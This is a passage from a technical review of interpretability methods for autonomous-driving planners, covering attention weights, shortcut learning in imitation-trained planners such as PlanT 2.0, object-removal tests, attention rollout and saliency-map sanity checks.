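Benabdelouahad and colleagues conclude that attention to the route follows the navigation part of the reward. That fits the difference between the basic and minimal agents. But the complete agent's attention to the route was half the minimal agent's, even though both had the same navigation terms. The researchers attribute this to the time-to-collision penalty, which they say redirected attention to other road users and the road. However, attention to other road users rose by only 1.4 percentage points, from 4.2% to 5.6%, while attention to the road's geometry rose by 9.4 points. The complete reward also added three terms at once, so the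 comparison can't isolate the effect of any one of them.

### Risk and attention in the three agents

Benabdelouahad and colleagues also tested whether the complete agent's attention to other road users rose with the risk of a collision. Their risk score is 0 when the soonest possible collision is at least three seconds away and 1 when it is immediate. The correlation was only 0.088 across all 3,676 time steps from 50 scenes, but it averaged 0.291 when they calculated it within each scene.

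Pooling scenes can hide a relationship that holds in every one of them. Suppose attention to other road users rises from 3% to 4% on a busy street as risk rises from 0.6 to 0.8. On a quiet street, it rises from 5% to 6% as risk rises from 0.1 to 0.3. The correlation within each street is 1, but the rank correlation across all four measurements is −0.6, because the busy street has more risk and less attention. Real scenes differ in similar ways. In 19 of the 50, the risk hardly changed, so those scenes added time steps but almost no information about how attention responds to risk.

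The researchers are right to prefer the within-scene figure for this question. But the two numbers don't cleanly compare the methods, because the higher one leaves out those 19 scenes. A correlation of 0.291 is also modest, and its direction differed between agents. In one scene, attention to other road users rose with risk for the complete agent (a correlation of 0.61) and fell with risk for the minimal agent (−0.39). Someone who had learned to read one agent's attention as a sign of danger would misread the other's.

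The attention figures come from only one trained model per reward, and the basic agent drove only three scenes, a total of 157 time steps, and crashed in two of them. The choice of scenes also matters a good deal. In a scene that all three agents drove, attention to the road was 47.6% for the basic agent, 41.9% for the complete agent and 40.2% for the minimal agent, a much smaller difference than in the overall averages.

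All three models started from the same random seed, the number that fixes a network's initial parameters. The researchers argue that this leaves the reward as the only possible cause of the differences, but it doesn't show how much two models with the same reward would differ if they started from different seeds. *On Model Stability as a Function of Random Seed* (2019) and *SEAT* (2022) both found that retraining a text classifier from another seed could substantially change its attention weights. Training several models per reward, each from a different seed, would show how much of the difference between the agents is due to chance. The doubling of attention to the route between the complete and minimal agents, measured over 50 scenes each, may well hold across seeds, but the basic agent's 7.1% is much less certain.

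### Correlations in place of causes

A network trained to imitate a driver can learn from anything that tends to accompany the driver's actions. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) retells the classic example of a network that can see the dashboard. The brake light comes on when the driver brakes for a hazard and stays on while the driver keeps braking, so the network may learn to brake when the light is on instead of when there is a hazard. Researchers call this causal confusion.

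Extra information can make a planner perform worse. A network that receives the car's own speed may learn the shortcut that a stopped car stays stopped, and one that receives past observations may learn to repeat its last action. *DriveMLP* (2026) tested the effect of telling a planner the car's own state, such as its speed, and the effect depended on the kind of training. The score of a transformer trained by imitation fell from 61.25 to 54.76, while the score of a simpler network trained by reinforcement learning rose from 78.79 to 90.38.

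More training data does not always stop a model from relying on a shortcut. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) describes a robot controller that could reproduce part of the expert's action exactly by copying one of its inputs, however much data there was. Removing the copied input may not help either. In *Aero-VPA* (2026), a flight controller had been copying the velocity command, and when that command was withheld, it relied on the measured velocity instead.

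Gerstenecker and colleagues looked for such shortcuts in PlanT 2.0 by changing its inputs and observing how its plan changed. The planner had learned from about 500,000 samples of a rule-based program's driving, and it normally steered around roadworks correctly. When the researchers moved the roadworks to the opposite lane or the side of the road, it still swerved as if they were in its own lane. When they removed the cones but left the warning sign standing in the lane, it drove straight at the sign. In training, the sign, the cones and the blocked lane always appeared together, so the planner could do well by reacting to the cones alone.

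The planner also used the car's own angle as a sign that the road was clear. The researchers placed the car behind an obstacle with traffic coming the other way, where it should wait, and turned it by hand. In all four scenarios they tried, the planned speed jumped to normal driving once the car had turned by about 10 to 15 degrees, although the oncoming traffic was still there. The program that the planner had learned to imitate began to pull out only when the road was clear, and the training data contained only successful drives, so a turned car had nearly always meant a clear road.

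Another shortcut involved a parked car that pulls out in front of the planner's car. PlanT 2.0 could recognise this scenario from the arrangement of the parked cars, and it braked before the parked car had moved. In CARLA, the time at which the parked car pulls out depends partly on the approaching car's speed, so braking early delayed the parked car and created a situation that was not in the planner's training data. At distances below six metres, the planner chose to continue at 36 km/h, and its car hit the other one.

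Shortcuts like these also affected how the planner responded to pedestrians. The planner did not receive its own speed, because in early experiments that input had led to causal confusion and lowered its performance. It seems to have used the speed limit instead. When the researchers raised the limit from 50 to 120 km/h with a pedestrian crossing ahead, the planned stopping point moved closer to the pedestrian.

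None of this was obvious from the planner's scores. On Bench2Drive, a set of 220 short test routes, it scored 92.4, compared with 97.0 for the program it had imitated. A version without the road map scored 93.3, so a planner could do well on that test with very little information about the road. The researchers warn that some of the faults may be specific to CARLA, and they demonstrated several of them by altering one scene. Even so, when two features always occur together in training, any network can learn to respond to the wrong one.

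Guo and colleagues found some evidence of the same problem with real camera images. They classed each road user that SparseDrive detected as physically relevant or irrelevant, mainly by whether it was in or approaching the car's path. On average, deleting a relevant road user changed the plan 9.5 times as much as deleting an irrelevant one, so the planner mostly relied on the right things. But deleting the most influential irrelevant road user in each frame changed the plan by 0.048 on average, about as much as deleting a typical relevant one (0.046). This comparison exaggerates the problem because it sets the largest of many values against an average. The problem is still worrying in the frames where it occurs, and the usual measure of planning error gives little sign of it. The planner's average distance from the human driver's path changed only from 0.89 to 0.96 metres when the researchers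 hid the road users they judged it to be wrongly relying on.

### Attention that is too narrow or too wide

Some researchers have tried to prevent shortcuts by controlling the weights during training. Kim (2026), in *Robust Imitation Learning with Attention Constraints and Risk Awareness for Motion Planning*, studied a planner that uses softmax weights to combine six facts about the car: two position coordinates, heading, speed, acceleration and steering angle. These weights can collapse onto one or two of the six, so the planner ignores the rest. An earlier planner, PlanTF, countered this by randomly hiding some of the facts during training. Kim instead limits how uneven the weights can be, using their average distance from an even split:

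unevenness = (1/6) × sum over the six weights of |weight − 1/6|

This value is 0 when all six weights are equal and 0.28 when one of them is 1. If its average over a batch of training examples exceeds a chosen limit, the training procedure adds a penalty, which grows for as long as the average stays above the limit. The planner still computes its weights in the usual way when it drives.

To see whether this reduced the planner's dependence on any one fact, Kim compared versions with all six facts and with five. On difficult scenes with reactive traffic, the two versions' scores differed by 0.38 points with the constraint, compared with 2.92 for PlanTF and 3.24 for a basic planner. The constrained planner had the smallest difference in five of Kim's six comparisons. But the basic planner has no attention weights over these facts, so its 3.24-point difference shows that a network can depend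 too heavily on one input without attention collapse. The constraint also makes the weights harder to interpret, since a fact may have a substantial weight only because the penalty required it.

*Not All Agents Matter* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tackled the opposite failure, in which attention spreads over so many road users, K, that each gets a weight of about 1/K. Their method calculates a collision risk for each road user from its distance and time to collision, assuming the worst of its predicted movements. It keeps only the riskiest few and adds a multiple of the risk to their scores before the softmax. On recorded drives, planned trajectories collided 0.08% of the time with this module and 0.15% without it. In a simpler version of the planner, raising the multiplier from 1 to 2 cut the collision rate from 0.133% to 0.088%, but raising it to 4 brought the rate back to 0.131%.

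An engineer can check the added risk by hand, which makes part of each weight traceable, but the rest of the score is still learned. One of the two methods concentrates the weights and the other spreads them evenly, so neither pattern is by itself a sign of a good planner.

### What attention can still diagnose

Attention patterns can be useful without explaining individual decisions. Benabdelouahad and colleagues propose using them to check a reward. If a designer adds a penalty for driving too close to others and attention to other road users doesn't rise, the penalty may not be having the intended effect. They present this as a supplement to safety testing and don't claim that attention explains the agent's decisions. *Teaching Vision-Language-Action Models What to See and Where to Look* (2026) similarly compares training methods by measuring how much attention falls on traffic objects.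 Such checks work best between versions of one system, where a sudden change in attention may reveal a fault in the training or the data.

How a planner relies on its input may also help predict when its plan will be bad. *Can Attribution Predict Planning Errors?* (2026) calculated which parts of the camera images three planners depended on and how concentrated that dependence was. The results correlated with errors in the planned trajectory and helped predict collision risk, including on scenes not used to develop the method. Such predictions can be useful even if nobody knows why the planner relied on those parts. However, the calculation is too slow to use while driving because it has to run the planner many times for each scene.

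A strange attention pattern does not always mean a fault. In one scene in *Driving on Registers*, the part of the planner that scores trajectories gave most of its attention to the rear camera, although a traffic light was visible ahead. Yet the planner scored very highly on obeying red lights.

Researchers can settle such a suspicion by changing the input. *VLG-Drive* (2026) found that the area along the car's intended path received 6.74 times as much attention as its size would suggest. It then replaced selected parts of the image data with an average and recalculated the trajectories, and found that they depended on a small number of locations concentrated along that path.

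## Do attention weights show which objects a planner relies on?

Engineers often read a driving network's attention weights as a ranking of the objects that mattered to its plan. Researchers can check this ranking by changing the weights or the scene and measuring how much the output changes. They first ran these checks on text-processing networks, and the results started a dispute that has since spread to driving.

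### The dispute in language processing

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) mainly studied recurrent networks that use a softmax to weight the words of a text before giving an answer, such as whether a film review is positive. They reasoned that weights that explain the answer should agree with other measures of which words matter, and that changing these weights should change the answer.

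They deleted each word in turn, recorded how much the answer changed, and used Kendall's tau to compare the ranking of words by this change with the ranking by attention weight. Tau is 1 when two rankings agree on every pair of words, 0 when they agree on half the pairs and −1 when they agree on none. The averages ranged from 0.05 to 0.44 across the datasets. For single sentences from film reviews, the average was about 0.34, so the rankings agreed on roughly two pairs out of three. A simpler network, which processed each word separately before weighting it, scored about 0.375 higher on average, probably because a recurrent network's record of one word also contains information about the words around it.

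For the other test, Jain and Wallace replaced the weights and kept everything else in the network fixed. One network gave a negative film review a score of 0.01, where 0 is negative and 1 is positive, and put a high weight on the word "waste". The researchers found another set of weights that emphasised "was" instead and still produced a score of 0.01. Shuffling the weights at random typically changed the score by only 0.006. One exception was when a network had concluded from hospital notes that a patient had diabetes. New weights did change that answer, probably because a few words in the notes were strong evidence.

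Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the first test convincing but objected to the second. Jain and Wallace had searched for new weights separately for each text, with no guarantee that a trained network would produce them. The full film reviews average 179 words, and the network's output is a single number, so many different weightings will give the same output. Wiegreffe and Pinter therefore trained a complete network to copy the original's answers while making its attention weights as different as possible. The copy classified texts about as well as the original, but its weights differed less than those Jain and Wallace had found text by text.

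They also showed that some of the tasks barely need attention. On one set of news articles, giving every word the same weight lowered the F1 score, a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1, only from 0.964 to 0.960. If different weights give the same answers on such a task, that is not evidence against attention as an explanation.

Their most relevant test for driving took the weights from one network and gave them to another. The second network was simpler and processed each word without its context. The table shows its F1 scores with weights from different sources:

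| Source of the weights | Diabetes notes | Anaemia notes | Film review sentences | Full film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All equal | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simpler network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| The original network | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| The copy with different weights | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original network's weights helped the simpler network on all four tasks, so they contain information about which words matter. The copy's weights were much worse on three of the tasks. On the anaemia notes, the copy's weights did as well as the original's, possibly because the two sets had stayed more similar there.

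However, weights that help a second network may still misrepresent what the first one relied on. Wiegreffe and Pinter accept this, and write that the existence of such copies should give pause to anyone looking for one faithful explanation. The two papers are more compatible than their titles suggest, because attention weights can be informative about a text without determining the network's answer.

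Later studies found that the result depends on the network and the task. Tutek and Šnajder (2020), in *Staying True to Your Word*, made attention in recurrent networks more faithful by adding a training objective for individual words. In *When and why do handcrafted cues help self-supervised anti-spoofing?* (2026), a study of faked-speech detection, attention correlated with the inputs' measured effect on one task (0.62) but not on another (−0.28, which could easily be chance). In *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic* (2026), a transformer working on a number theory problem depended most on its input for the prime number 31, even though that input's attention weight was below 0.01. The input for 11 had one of the highest weights but was not among the ten with the largest effect.

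Attention weights are also never negative, so they don't show whether an input counted for or against an answer. Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, removed the input with the highest weight and checked whether the network became less confident in its answer. Confidence instead rose in 31% of cases on a set of customer reviews, 28% on news articles and 40% on questions about images, which means the removed input had been counting against the answer in those cases. Likewise, a high weight on a vehicle doesn't show whether that vehicle raised or lowered the planned speed.

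### Masking regions of a camera image

*Interpretable Learning for Self-Driving Cars by Visualizing Causal Attention* (Kim and Canny, 2017) tested attention in a driving network two years before this dispute. The network learned from about 16 hours of recorded driving. It divides each front-camera image into a grid of 200 cells, multiplies each cell's features by a softmax weight and uses the weighted features to predict how sharply to turn.

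Kim and Canny grouped the highly weighted areas into blobs, blanked out one blob at a time and measured the effect on the steering prediction. On two of their datasets, 62% and 58% of the blobs were spurious. They suggest that the network has to give a place some weight before its later layers can identify what is there, so it also gives weight to trees and bushes where road signs often stand.

They then displayed only the blobs that had an effect. This removes false alarms, but it can't recover an important region that the weights left out, because they used the weights to choose which regions to test. This risk is smaller in their network than in a transformer. Their network multiplies a cell's features by its weight before they can affect the steering, so a cell with a weight near zero contributes very little at that moment. In a transformer, an object with a low weight in the last layer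 may already have passed its information to one with a high weight.

### A driver that reacts to one vehicle

Renz, Chitta and colleagues (2022) reported a much more favourable result for PlanT, the predecessor of PlanT 2.0. PlanT computes its trajectory from a special token that gathers information about the surrounding vehicles and the route. The researchers scored each vehicle's relevance by adding up the attention weights it received from this token across all layers and heads.

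The test of the relevance scores used the rule-based program whose driving PlanT had learned to imitate. This program normally checks for collisions with every vehicle, but in the test it could react only to the vehicle with the highest relevance score at that moment.

When the program could react only to the vehicle with the highest PlanT attention weight, it kept 96.8% of its normal driving score, which combines the share of the route completed with penalties for collisions and other infractions. When it could react only to the nearest vehicle, it kept 29.1%, so PlanT's weights were a much better guide than distance. In one scene, a distant vehicle had the highest weight because the two closer ones were moving away at high speed. In another, the highest weight went to a vehicle close behind the car, and the program missed the vehicle that mattered.

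Renz and colleagues also report a baseline of 82.8%, but it comes from a different planner, PlanCNN, which receives the vehicles and route drawn as an image. They deleted each vehicle from the image and chose the one whose absence changed PlanCNN's trajectory most. The 14-point gap between attention and object removal could therefore come from the planner, the scoring method or both. A removal test on PlanT itself would have separated the two effects.

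### Last-layer, sum and rollout scores

PlanT measures relevance with the sum score, one of three scores that Lusvarghi and Gozalvez compared on PlanT 2.0. A small made-up network shows how the three scores can disagree.

The network has two layers with one head each, and its plan token collects information from a van token and a bus token. In the first layer, the plan token gives a weight of 0.2 to the van token and 0.8 to the bus token. The van token gives 0.4 to itself and 0.6 to the bus token, and the bus token gives all its weight to itself. In the second layer, the plan token gives 0.7 to the van token and 0.3 to the bus token.

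Here the last-layer score is the final pair of weights, and the sum score adds the plan token's weights from both layers. Attention rollout, which Abnar and Zuidema (2020) introduced in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, instead traces how content moves from layer to layer. A transformer layer adds new content to whatever a token already holds, so rollout assumes that half of each token's content stays and half arrives through attention:

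A = 0.5 × W + 0.5 × I

W is a layer's table of attention weights, averaged over its heads, and I is the identity matrix, which represents each token keeping its own content. Multiplying the A tables of all the layers gives the share of the final plan token that rollout assigns to each input. The van's share is 0.295, the sum of its direct path to the plan token in the first layer (0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05) and its path through its own token in the second (0.35 × 0.7 = 0.245).

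| Score | Van | Bus | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last layer | 0.70 | 0.30 | Van |
| Sum | 0.90 | 1.10 | Bus |
| Rollout | 0.295 | 0.455 | Bus |

The other 0.25 in the rollout score belongs to the plan token's own starting content.

Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout on a six-layer transformer that predicts whether a verb should be singular or plural. They replaced each word in turn with a placeholder and measured the effect on the prediction. This effect had a correlation of 0.29 with last-layer weights and 0.71 with rollout scores. Rollout's advantage nearly disappeared in a model that classified sentence sentiment. For that model, they used a gradient-based measure for comparison, and the correlations were 0.09 for the last layer and 0.13 for rollout.

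Rollout also ignores much of what a transformer does. In *Interior interpretability with attention rollout*, Biccari, Huang and Zuazua (2026) note that it omits how each layer transforms the content before passing it on, and the sublayers that process each token separately. They also describe how the rows of the product can become more and more alike when rollout multiplies many tables together, until it traces every token to the inputs in nearly the same proportions. This effect grew stronger with depth in the networks they trained to estimate people's age from metabolic measurements. If it also occurred in a planner, rollout would rank the vehicles almost identically for speed and for steering, even if one vehicle affected only the speed.

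### Deleting objects from 80,000 scenes

To find out which objects PlanT 2.0 actually relied on, Lusvarghi and Gozalvez used the object removal test. They simulated more than 80,000 scenes, deleted one object at a time, reran the planner and compared the new plan with the original. Their measure of an object's relevance is:

relevance = the larger of (change in planned speed / 2.0 m/s) and (average shift of the path / 1.5 m)

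An object counts as relevant if this value is greater than 1.

To turn attention scores into a list of relevant objects, they ranked the objects by score and went down the ranking until one object's score was more than β times the next one's. They listed that object and all those above it. Suppose four objects have scores of 0.40, 0.30, 0.10 and 0.08. If β is 1.1, the list ends after the first object, because 0.40 is 1.33 times 0.30. If β is 2.0, the list ends after the second, because 0.30 is three times 0.10. If no score is more than β times the next, the list is empty.

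The researchers then calculated recall, the share of relevant objects that appeared on the list, and precision, the share of listed objects that were relevant. Last-layer scores did worst on both at every value of β. The sum score found more of the relevant objects, while rollout listed fewer irrelevant ones. The table shows the best recall and precision for the sum score:

| Scene | Recall, one relevant object | Precision, one object listed | Recall, two relevant objects | Precision, two objects listed |
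|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight road, one lane each way | 98.3% | 27.9% | no such scenes | 25.8% |
| Straight road, several lanes each way | 90.5% | 25.1% | 48.6% | 18.5% |
| Junction, one lane each way | 85.5% | 52.0% | 48.1% | 49.4% |
| Junction, several lanes each way | 85.3% | 50.9% | 47.6% | 47.3% |

The recall figures are for a β of 1.1 and the precision figures for a β of 2.0, so no single setting achieved both.

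The highest figure, 98.3%, is the least impressive because on a straight road with one lane in each direction, usually only the vehicle ahead can affect the car. A rule that always named that vehicle would do about as well. Attention's tendency to pick out the vehicle ahead caused errors at junctions. In one scene, it picked out the vehicle directly ahead, which was already leaving the junction, and missed another that was crossing the car's path. Lusvarghi and Gozalvez suggest that PlanT 2.0 may have acquired this tendency from the program it learned to imitate, which sets its speed according to the vehicle in front.

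The list rule may be largely responsible for the low recall of about 48% when two objects are relevant. With a β of 1.1, the list ends after one object whenever the top score is more than 10% above the next. A one-object list can include only one of the two relevant objects, so its recall can't exceed 50%. The three reported figures are all just below that limit. They are consistent with a ranking that nearly always puts one of the relevant objects first, but they indicate little about whether the other comes second or tenth. Recall for the two highest-ranked objects would show how often the other comes second.

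The low precision is a more serious problem. On straight roads, about three quarters of the listed objects had no measurable influence on the plan. Some of these false alarms come from scenes in which no object was relevant. Softmax weights must sum to one even in those scenes, so an object can easily stand out without affecting the plan.

### Why the two driving results differ

Renz and colleagues tested whether PlanT's attention weights were useful to another driver, a rule-based program, whereas Lusvarghi and Gozalvez removed objects to test whether those with high weights influenced PlanT 2.0 itself. The two tests can give different results. If a network gave a crossing vehicle the highest weight but planned to drive straight into it, the rule-based program would still brake for that vehicle and score well. Deleting the vehicle would leave the network's plan unchanged, so the high weight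 would count as an error in the removal test.

PlanT's test also does not penalize false alarms. In an invented example, the weights single out the vehicle ahead at each of 100 moments, but that vehicle matters in only five of them. In the other 95, the rule-based program checks for a collision, finds none and drives on as it would have done anyway, so its score is still perfect. In the removal test, the same weights would have a recall of 100% and a precision of 5%.

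PlanT's test also rarely requires the attention weights to identify more than one vehicle at a time. The rule-based program brakes because of a single vehicle, and the weights can select a different one a moment later. Lusvarghi and Gozalvez, by contrast, judged each scene as a snapshot in which attention had to identify every relevant object at once.

The results are therefore less contradictory than they seem. When exactly one object mattered, PlanT 2.0's attention usually identified it, with a recall between 85% and 98%, and the rule-based program needs only that one vehicle. Attention was much worse at indicating whether any object mattered. An engineer investigating why a car braked already knows that something probably mattered, so the top of the ranking is a reasonable place to start. In an ordinary moment of driving, the same ranking will often suggest that an object mattered when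 none did.

### Limits of the object removal test

The removal test has weaknesses that may explain some of attention's apparent errors. Lusvarghi and Gozalvez set the limits of 2 m/s and 1.5 metres to exclude changes caused only by the order of the objects, but the test also misses real effects below those limits. If a pedestrian lowers the planned speed from 10 to 8.1 m/s, the car needs about a third less distance to brake to a stop, yet the test classes the pedestrian as irrelevant. A swerve that moves half of the path's 20 points by 2.8 metres would not count either, because the average shift is 1.4 metres.

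A more basic problem arises when two objects have the same effect. Suppose two pedestrians cross the road side by side and the car plans to stop. If a researcher deletes either one, the car still has to stop for the other. The plan may not change, so both pedestrians can be classed as irrelevant even though they are the only reason the car is stopping. If both had high attention weights, those weights would be counted as two false alarms.

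Lusvarghi, Gozalvez and Urbano Hidalgo (2026) describe a similar case in *Self-Supervised Relevance Modelling in Autonomous Driving via Counterfactual Analysis*. A car waits to turn left at a T-junction while two vehicles approach, and deleting either vehicle leaves the car waiting for the other. They instead compare the trajectory the planner computes with no other road users to the one it computes with a single object added. The object's relevance is the average distance between the two trajectories over the next five seconds. Either vehicle on its own makes the car wait, so this test correctly identifies both as relevant.

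In one example from Lusvarghi and colleagues, a vehicle turning across the car's path shifted the planned positions by an average of 6.1 metres, while another vehicle, which stopped and gave way, had no effect. They note that human annotators had labelled a vehicle like the second one as relevant in an earlier dataset, and they consider their own measure more accurate. It is more accurate about what the planner relies on. But a planner that overlooks a pedestrian would also produce a value of zero, so distinguishing a harmless object from one the planner has wrongly ignored requires a separate judgement of which objects should matter.

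Adding single objects to an empty scene misses objects that matter only in combination. Suppose a slow vehicle is ahead of the car and another vehicle blocks the lane the car would use to overtake. The second vehicle would have no effect on an otherwise empty road, but with the slow one ahead, it forces the car to slow down.

| Scene | Found by deleting one object | Found by adding one object |
|---|---|---|
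| Two pedestrians crossing side by side | Neither | Both |
| Slow vehicle ahead, another blocking the overtaking lane | Both | Only the vehicle ahead |

Researchers could run both tests and investigate any object for which the results differ. They could also delete objects in pairs, but a scene with 30 objects requires 435 pair deletions, compared with 30 single deletions. Lusvarghi and colleagues report that Autoware, the open-source driving software they tested, takes about 160 milliseconds to compute a trajectory. The single deletions would therefore take almost five seconds and the pairs more than a minute, which is acceptable after an incident but too slow while driving. For one junction, Lusvarghi and colleagues trained a small model that predicts the result of the single-object test in 0.9 milliseconds per object, with a typical error of half a metre. Even with perfect predictions,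 this model would miss the same effects of combined objects that the single-object test misses.

Some planners need neither test, because their code identifies the road user that triggered each action and an engineer can log it. Refaat and colleagues obtained the correct rankings for their training data this way from Waymo's planner. PlanT 2.0 has no such code, because its network produces the whole plan.

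### What applies to generated weights

An engineer doesn't need attention rollout or any other way of combining layers to find out what a generated weight does, because the weight enters the planner at a known line of its code.

Renz and colleagues' test used PlanT's attention in much the same way, because a separate program acted on the vehicle that the weights selected. Their 96.8% is therefore better evidence that a network can usefully direct another planner than that its attention explains its own plan. *Control-Aware Prediction Objectives for Autonomous Driving* (2022) similarly uses attention during training, multiplying the error in each pedestrian's predicted movement by an attention weight so that errors count for more when the pedestrian is likely to affect the car. The effect of each weight on the total error is exact, but it is less certain that the pedestrian deserves that weight,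 because the weights come from a network that only imitates the planner.

A high generated weight still doesn't prove that an object changed the plan. In the earlier cut-in example, the planner makes the same decision with sampling probabilities of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.9, much as Jain and Wallace's alternative weights led to the same score for the film review. Only rerunning the planner with other weights shows whether the decision depends on them.

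The object removal test also needs a change to work on a planner with an attention generator. Deleting a vehicle from the scene also changes the weights of all the other vehicles. In the lane-change example, the three neighbours had weights of 0.66, 0.24 and 0.10. If an engineer deletes the vehicle that is cutting in, the weight of the vehicle nearest the path rises from 0.24 to 0.71. The plan might then change because the first vehicle has gone or because the second now has about three times the weight.

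Two further runs can separate these effects. In the first, the engineer deletes the vehicle from the planner's scene but keeps the other vehicles' weights unchanged. This measures how much the planner responds to the vehicle itself. In the second, the engineer hides the vehicle only from the generator, keeps it in the planner's scene with its old weight, and uses the new weights for the other vehicles. This measures how much the vehicle affects the plan by changing the other vehicles' weights.

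Neither run shows which of the vehicle's features made the generator give it a weight of 0.66. If the generator is a transformer, an engineer might look for the answer in its internal attention weights, but these would need the same testing as PlanT 2.0's.

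## What do other explanation methods reveal?

Suppose a car with a LEADER-type generator has to brake hard when a vehicle from the next lane cuts in. The log shows that the generator had given the cut-in a sampling probability of only 0.02. An engineer reruns the planner with 0.3 and finds that the car would have slowed down in good time. The low weight therefore contributed to the near miss, and the engineer now wants to know why the network produced it. (The case is invented.)

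An engineer could use attribution to trace an output back to the parts of the input that influenced it, or a surrogate model to imitate the network with rules or states a person can read. A designer could also restrict the network itself so that at least part of its computation is readable.

### Gradients

The gradient of an output measures how much the output would change if one input changed very slightly. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) gives the minimal example of a model that computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, whose gradient is the pair (w₁, w₂). For a large network, one backward pass through the layers gives the gradient for every input and takes only a few times as long as running the network. For images, researchers usually display the gradients as a saliency map, a heatmap of the pixels to which the output is most sensitive.

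Gradients describe only small changes, so they can miss the reason for a low weight. Suppose the generator computes the cut-in's score, before the softmax, like this:

score = 4 × max(0, 1 − gap) + 0.2 × closing speed

The gap is the vehicle's distance from the car's lane in metres, and the closing speed is in metres per second. With a gap of 1.5 metres and a closing speed of 5, the score is 1. A slightly smaller gap would still add nothing, so the gradient for the gap is zero and a saliency map would show only the speed. Yet the gap is the main reason the score is low, because a gap of 0.25 metres would have added 3 points.

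The integrated gradients method avoids this by comparing the scene with a baseline. It moves in small steps from the baseline to the actual input and adds up the gradients along the way, so the shares of all the inputs sum to the difference in output. The baseline is usually a blank image, but *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks* (Danesh, Koul and colleagues, 2020) used a second real observation. The engineer could likewise choose as the baseline a scene where the generator gave a cut-in a high weight. If the gap in that scene was 0.25 metres and the closing speed was 10, the score was 5. Integrated gradients would then attribute 3 points of the 4-point difference to the gap and 1 to the speed.

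The result depends on the baseline. If the baseline were a scene with a gap of 1.2 metres, the gap would get no share, because it adds nothing to either score. The engineer learns why this cut-in scored lower than another specific cut-in, which is often more useful to know, but needs to justify the choice of that other scene.

Softmax also makes low weights harder to explain with a saliency map. The gradient of a weight w with respect to its own score is w(1 − w), which is 0.25 for a weight of 0.5 but only 0.02 for a weight of 0.02. A saliency map of a low weight will therefore be faint everywhere, whatever the cause. Using the score instead of the weight solves this, but the score leaves out the competing intentions, whose high scores may have pushed the weight down, so the engineer needs to look at both.

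### Randomising the network

Some saliency maps look sensible but have little to do with the network. Adebayo and colleagues proposed testing for this by replacing the trained parameters with random ones, all at once or one layer at a time, and computing the map again. The map should change because the network has lost what it learned. A companion test compares maps from a network trained on shuffled labels with maps from one trained on the correct labels. A map that depends on neither the parameters nor the training data can't help anyone find a fault in the network. According to *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), a review of saliency methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM produced such maps.

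Whether a method fails may depend on the test images. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images containing several objects and trained one network to identify a shape and another to identify a digit. The maps highlighted the object each network had learned to use and clearly differed from those of a random network. Guided Backpropagation passed this version of the test. If an image has only one object, a trained network and a random one may both produce a map of that object because there is little else to highlight. Traffic scenes are more like the images with several objects, so the 2021 result is probably the better guide for driving.

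*Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) applied both tests to networks that locate objects in images. The parameter test would take little compute to run on an attention generator. If the map for the cut-in looks the same after the engineer randomises the parameters, the map is useless. If it changes, it depends on what the network learned, but the engineer could still misread it.

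### Testing what people read into saliency maps

Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, studied how researchers interpret saliency maps of networks that learn to play Atari video games. In 11 papers, they found 46 claims based on such maps. Forty of these proposed an explanation of the network's behaviour, but only three came with any further experiment.

They then tested three such explanations by changing the game itself, without giving the network distorted images. In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks, and a popular explanation is that networks learn to aim at a tunnel through the wall. The saliency map highlighted the tunnel, but the highlight faded when the researchers moved the bricks to one side and grew stronger when they moved them to the other. Moving the ball and paddle as well did not restore it. The highlight depended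 on the tunnel's position on the screen, which an ability to recognise tunnels would not explain.

In Amidar, a maze game with enemies, the saliency map often highlighted the displayed score as strongly as the player's own character. The researchers froze the score, made it count down, reset it at intervals or replaced it with random numbers. The network played worse to varying degrees, usually because its character died early, but the saliency of the score hardly changed. The correlation between the change in performance and the change in saliency was between 0.04 and 0.27. The map correctly showed that the score influenced the network, but not how it did so or when that influence would do harm.

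The last test most resembles the cut-in. Enemies near the player seemed more salient, which suggested that the network watched for nearby threats. Over 1,000 frames, two of the five enemies showed a weak correlation in that direction (−0.30 and −0.28), and the other three showed almost none or the opposite. When the researchers moved the enemies closer or further away, the correlations almost vanished, ranging from −0.06 to 0.04. An engineer who sees a faint patch on the vehicle that cut in might similarly conclude that the generator ignored it because it was too far away. Atrey and colleagues recommend treating such a conclusion as a hypothesis to test. The engineer would move the vehicle closer in simulation and see whether its weight rises.

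They also warn that repeated changes of this kind would not work well on recurrent networks, because these networks have memory. The engineer would therefore have to replay the seconds before the cut-in to LEADER's generator, with the vehicle in its new position throughout.

### Searching for influential image regions

A different kind of attribution blanks out parts of the input and reruns the planner. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Attribution Predict Risk?*, designed a search of this kind for planners that use six cameras. They divide the images into small regions of similar colour and look for a set of regions, S, that scores highly on:

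F(S) = a × (change in the plan when S is removed) − b × (change in the plan when only S is kept)

The changes are distances between trajectories, and a and b are chosen constants. Suppose removing a lorry from the images shifts the plan by 2 metres, and keeping only the lorry shifts it by 0.3 metres. With both constants at 1, the lorry scores 1.7. To score well, a region has to shift the plan a lot when removed and only a little when kept alone, because some regions disturb the plan when blanked but don't contain enough information to produce it.

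Testing every possible set would take far too long, so the search combines neighbouring regions into groups and repeatedly adds the group that raises F most. It then ranks the small regions within each group in the same way. Even so, it took an average of 174 seconds per scene for the planner GenAD, 268 for BridgeAD and 1,270 for UniAD. A fuller search took up to 1 hour 46 minutes. The faster search lost some accuracy but was clearly better than blanking regions at random. Blanked images also look unlike anything in the training data, so some of the measured change may come from the blanking.

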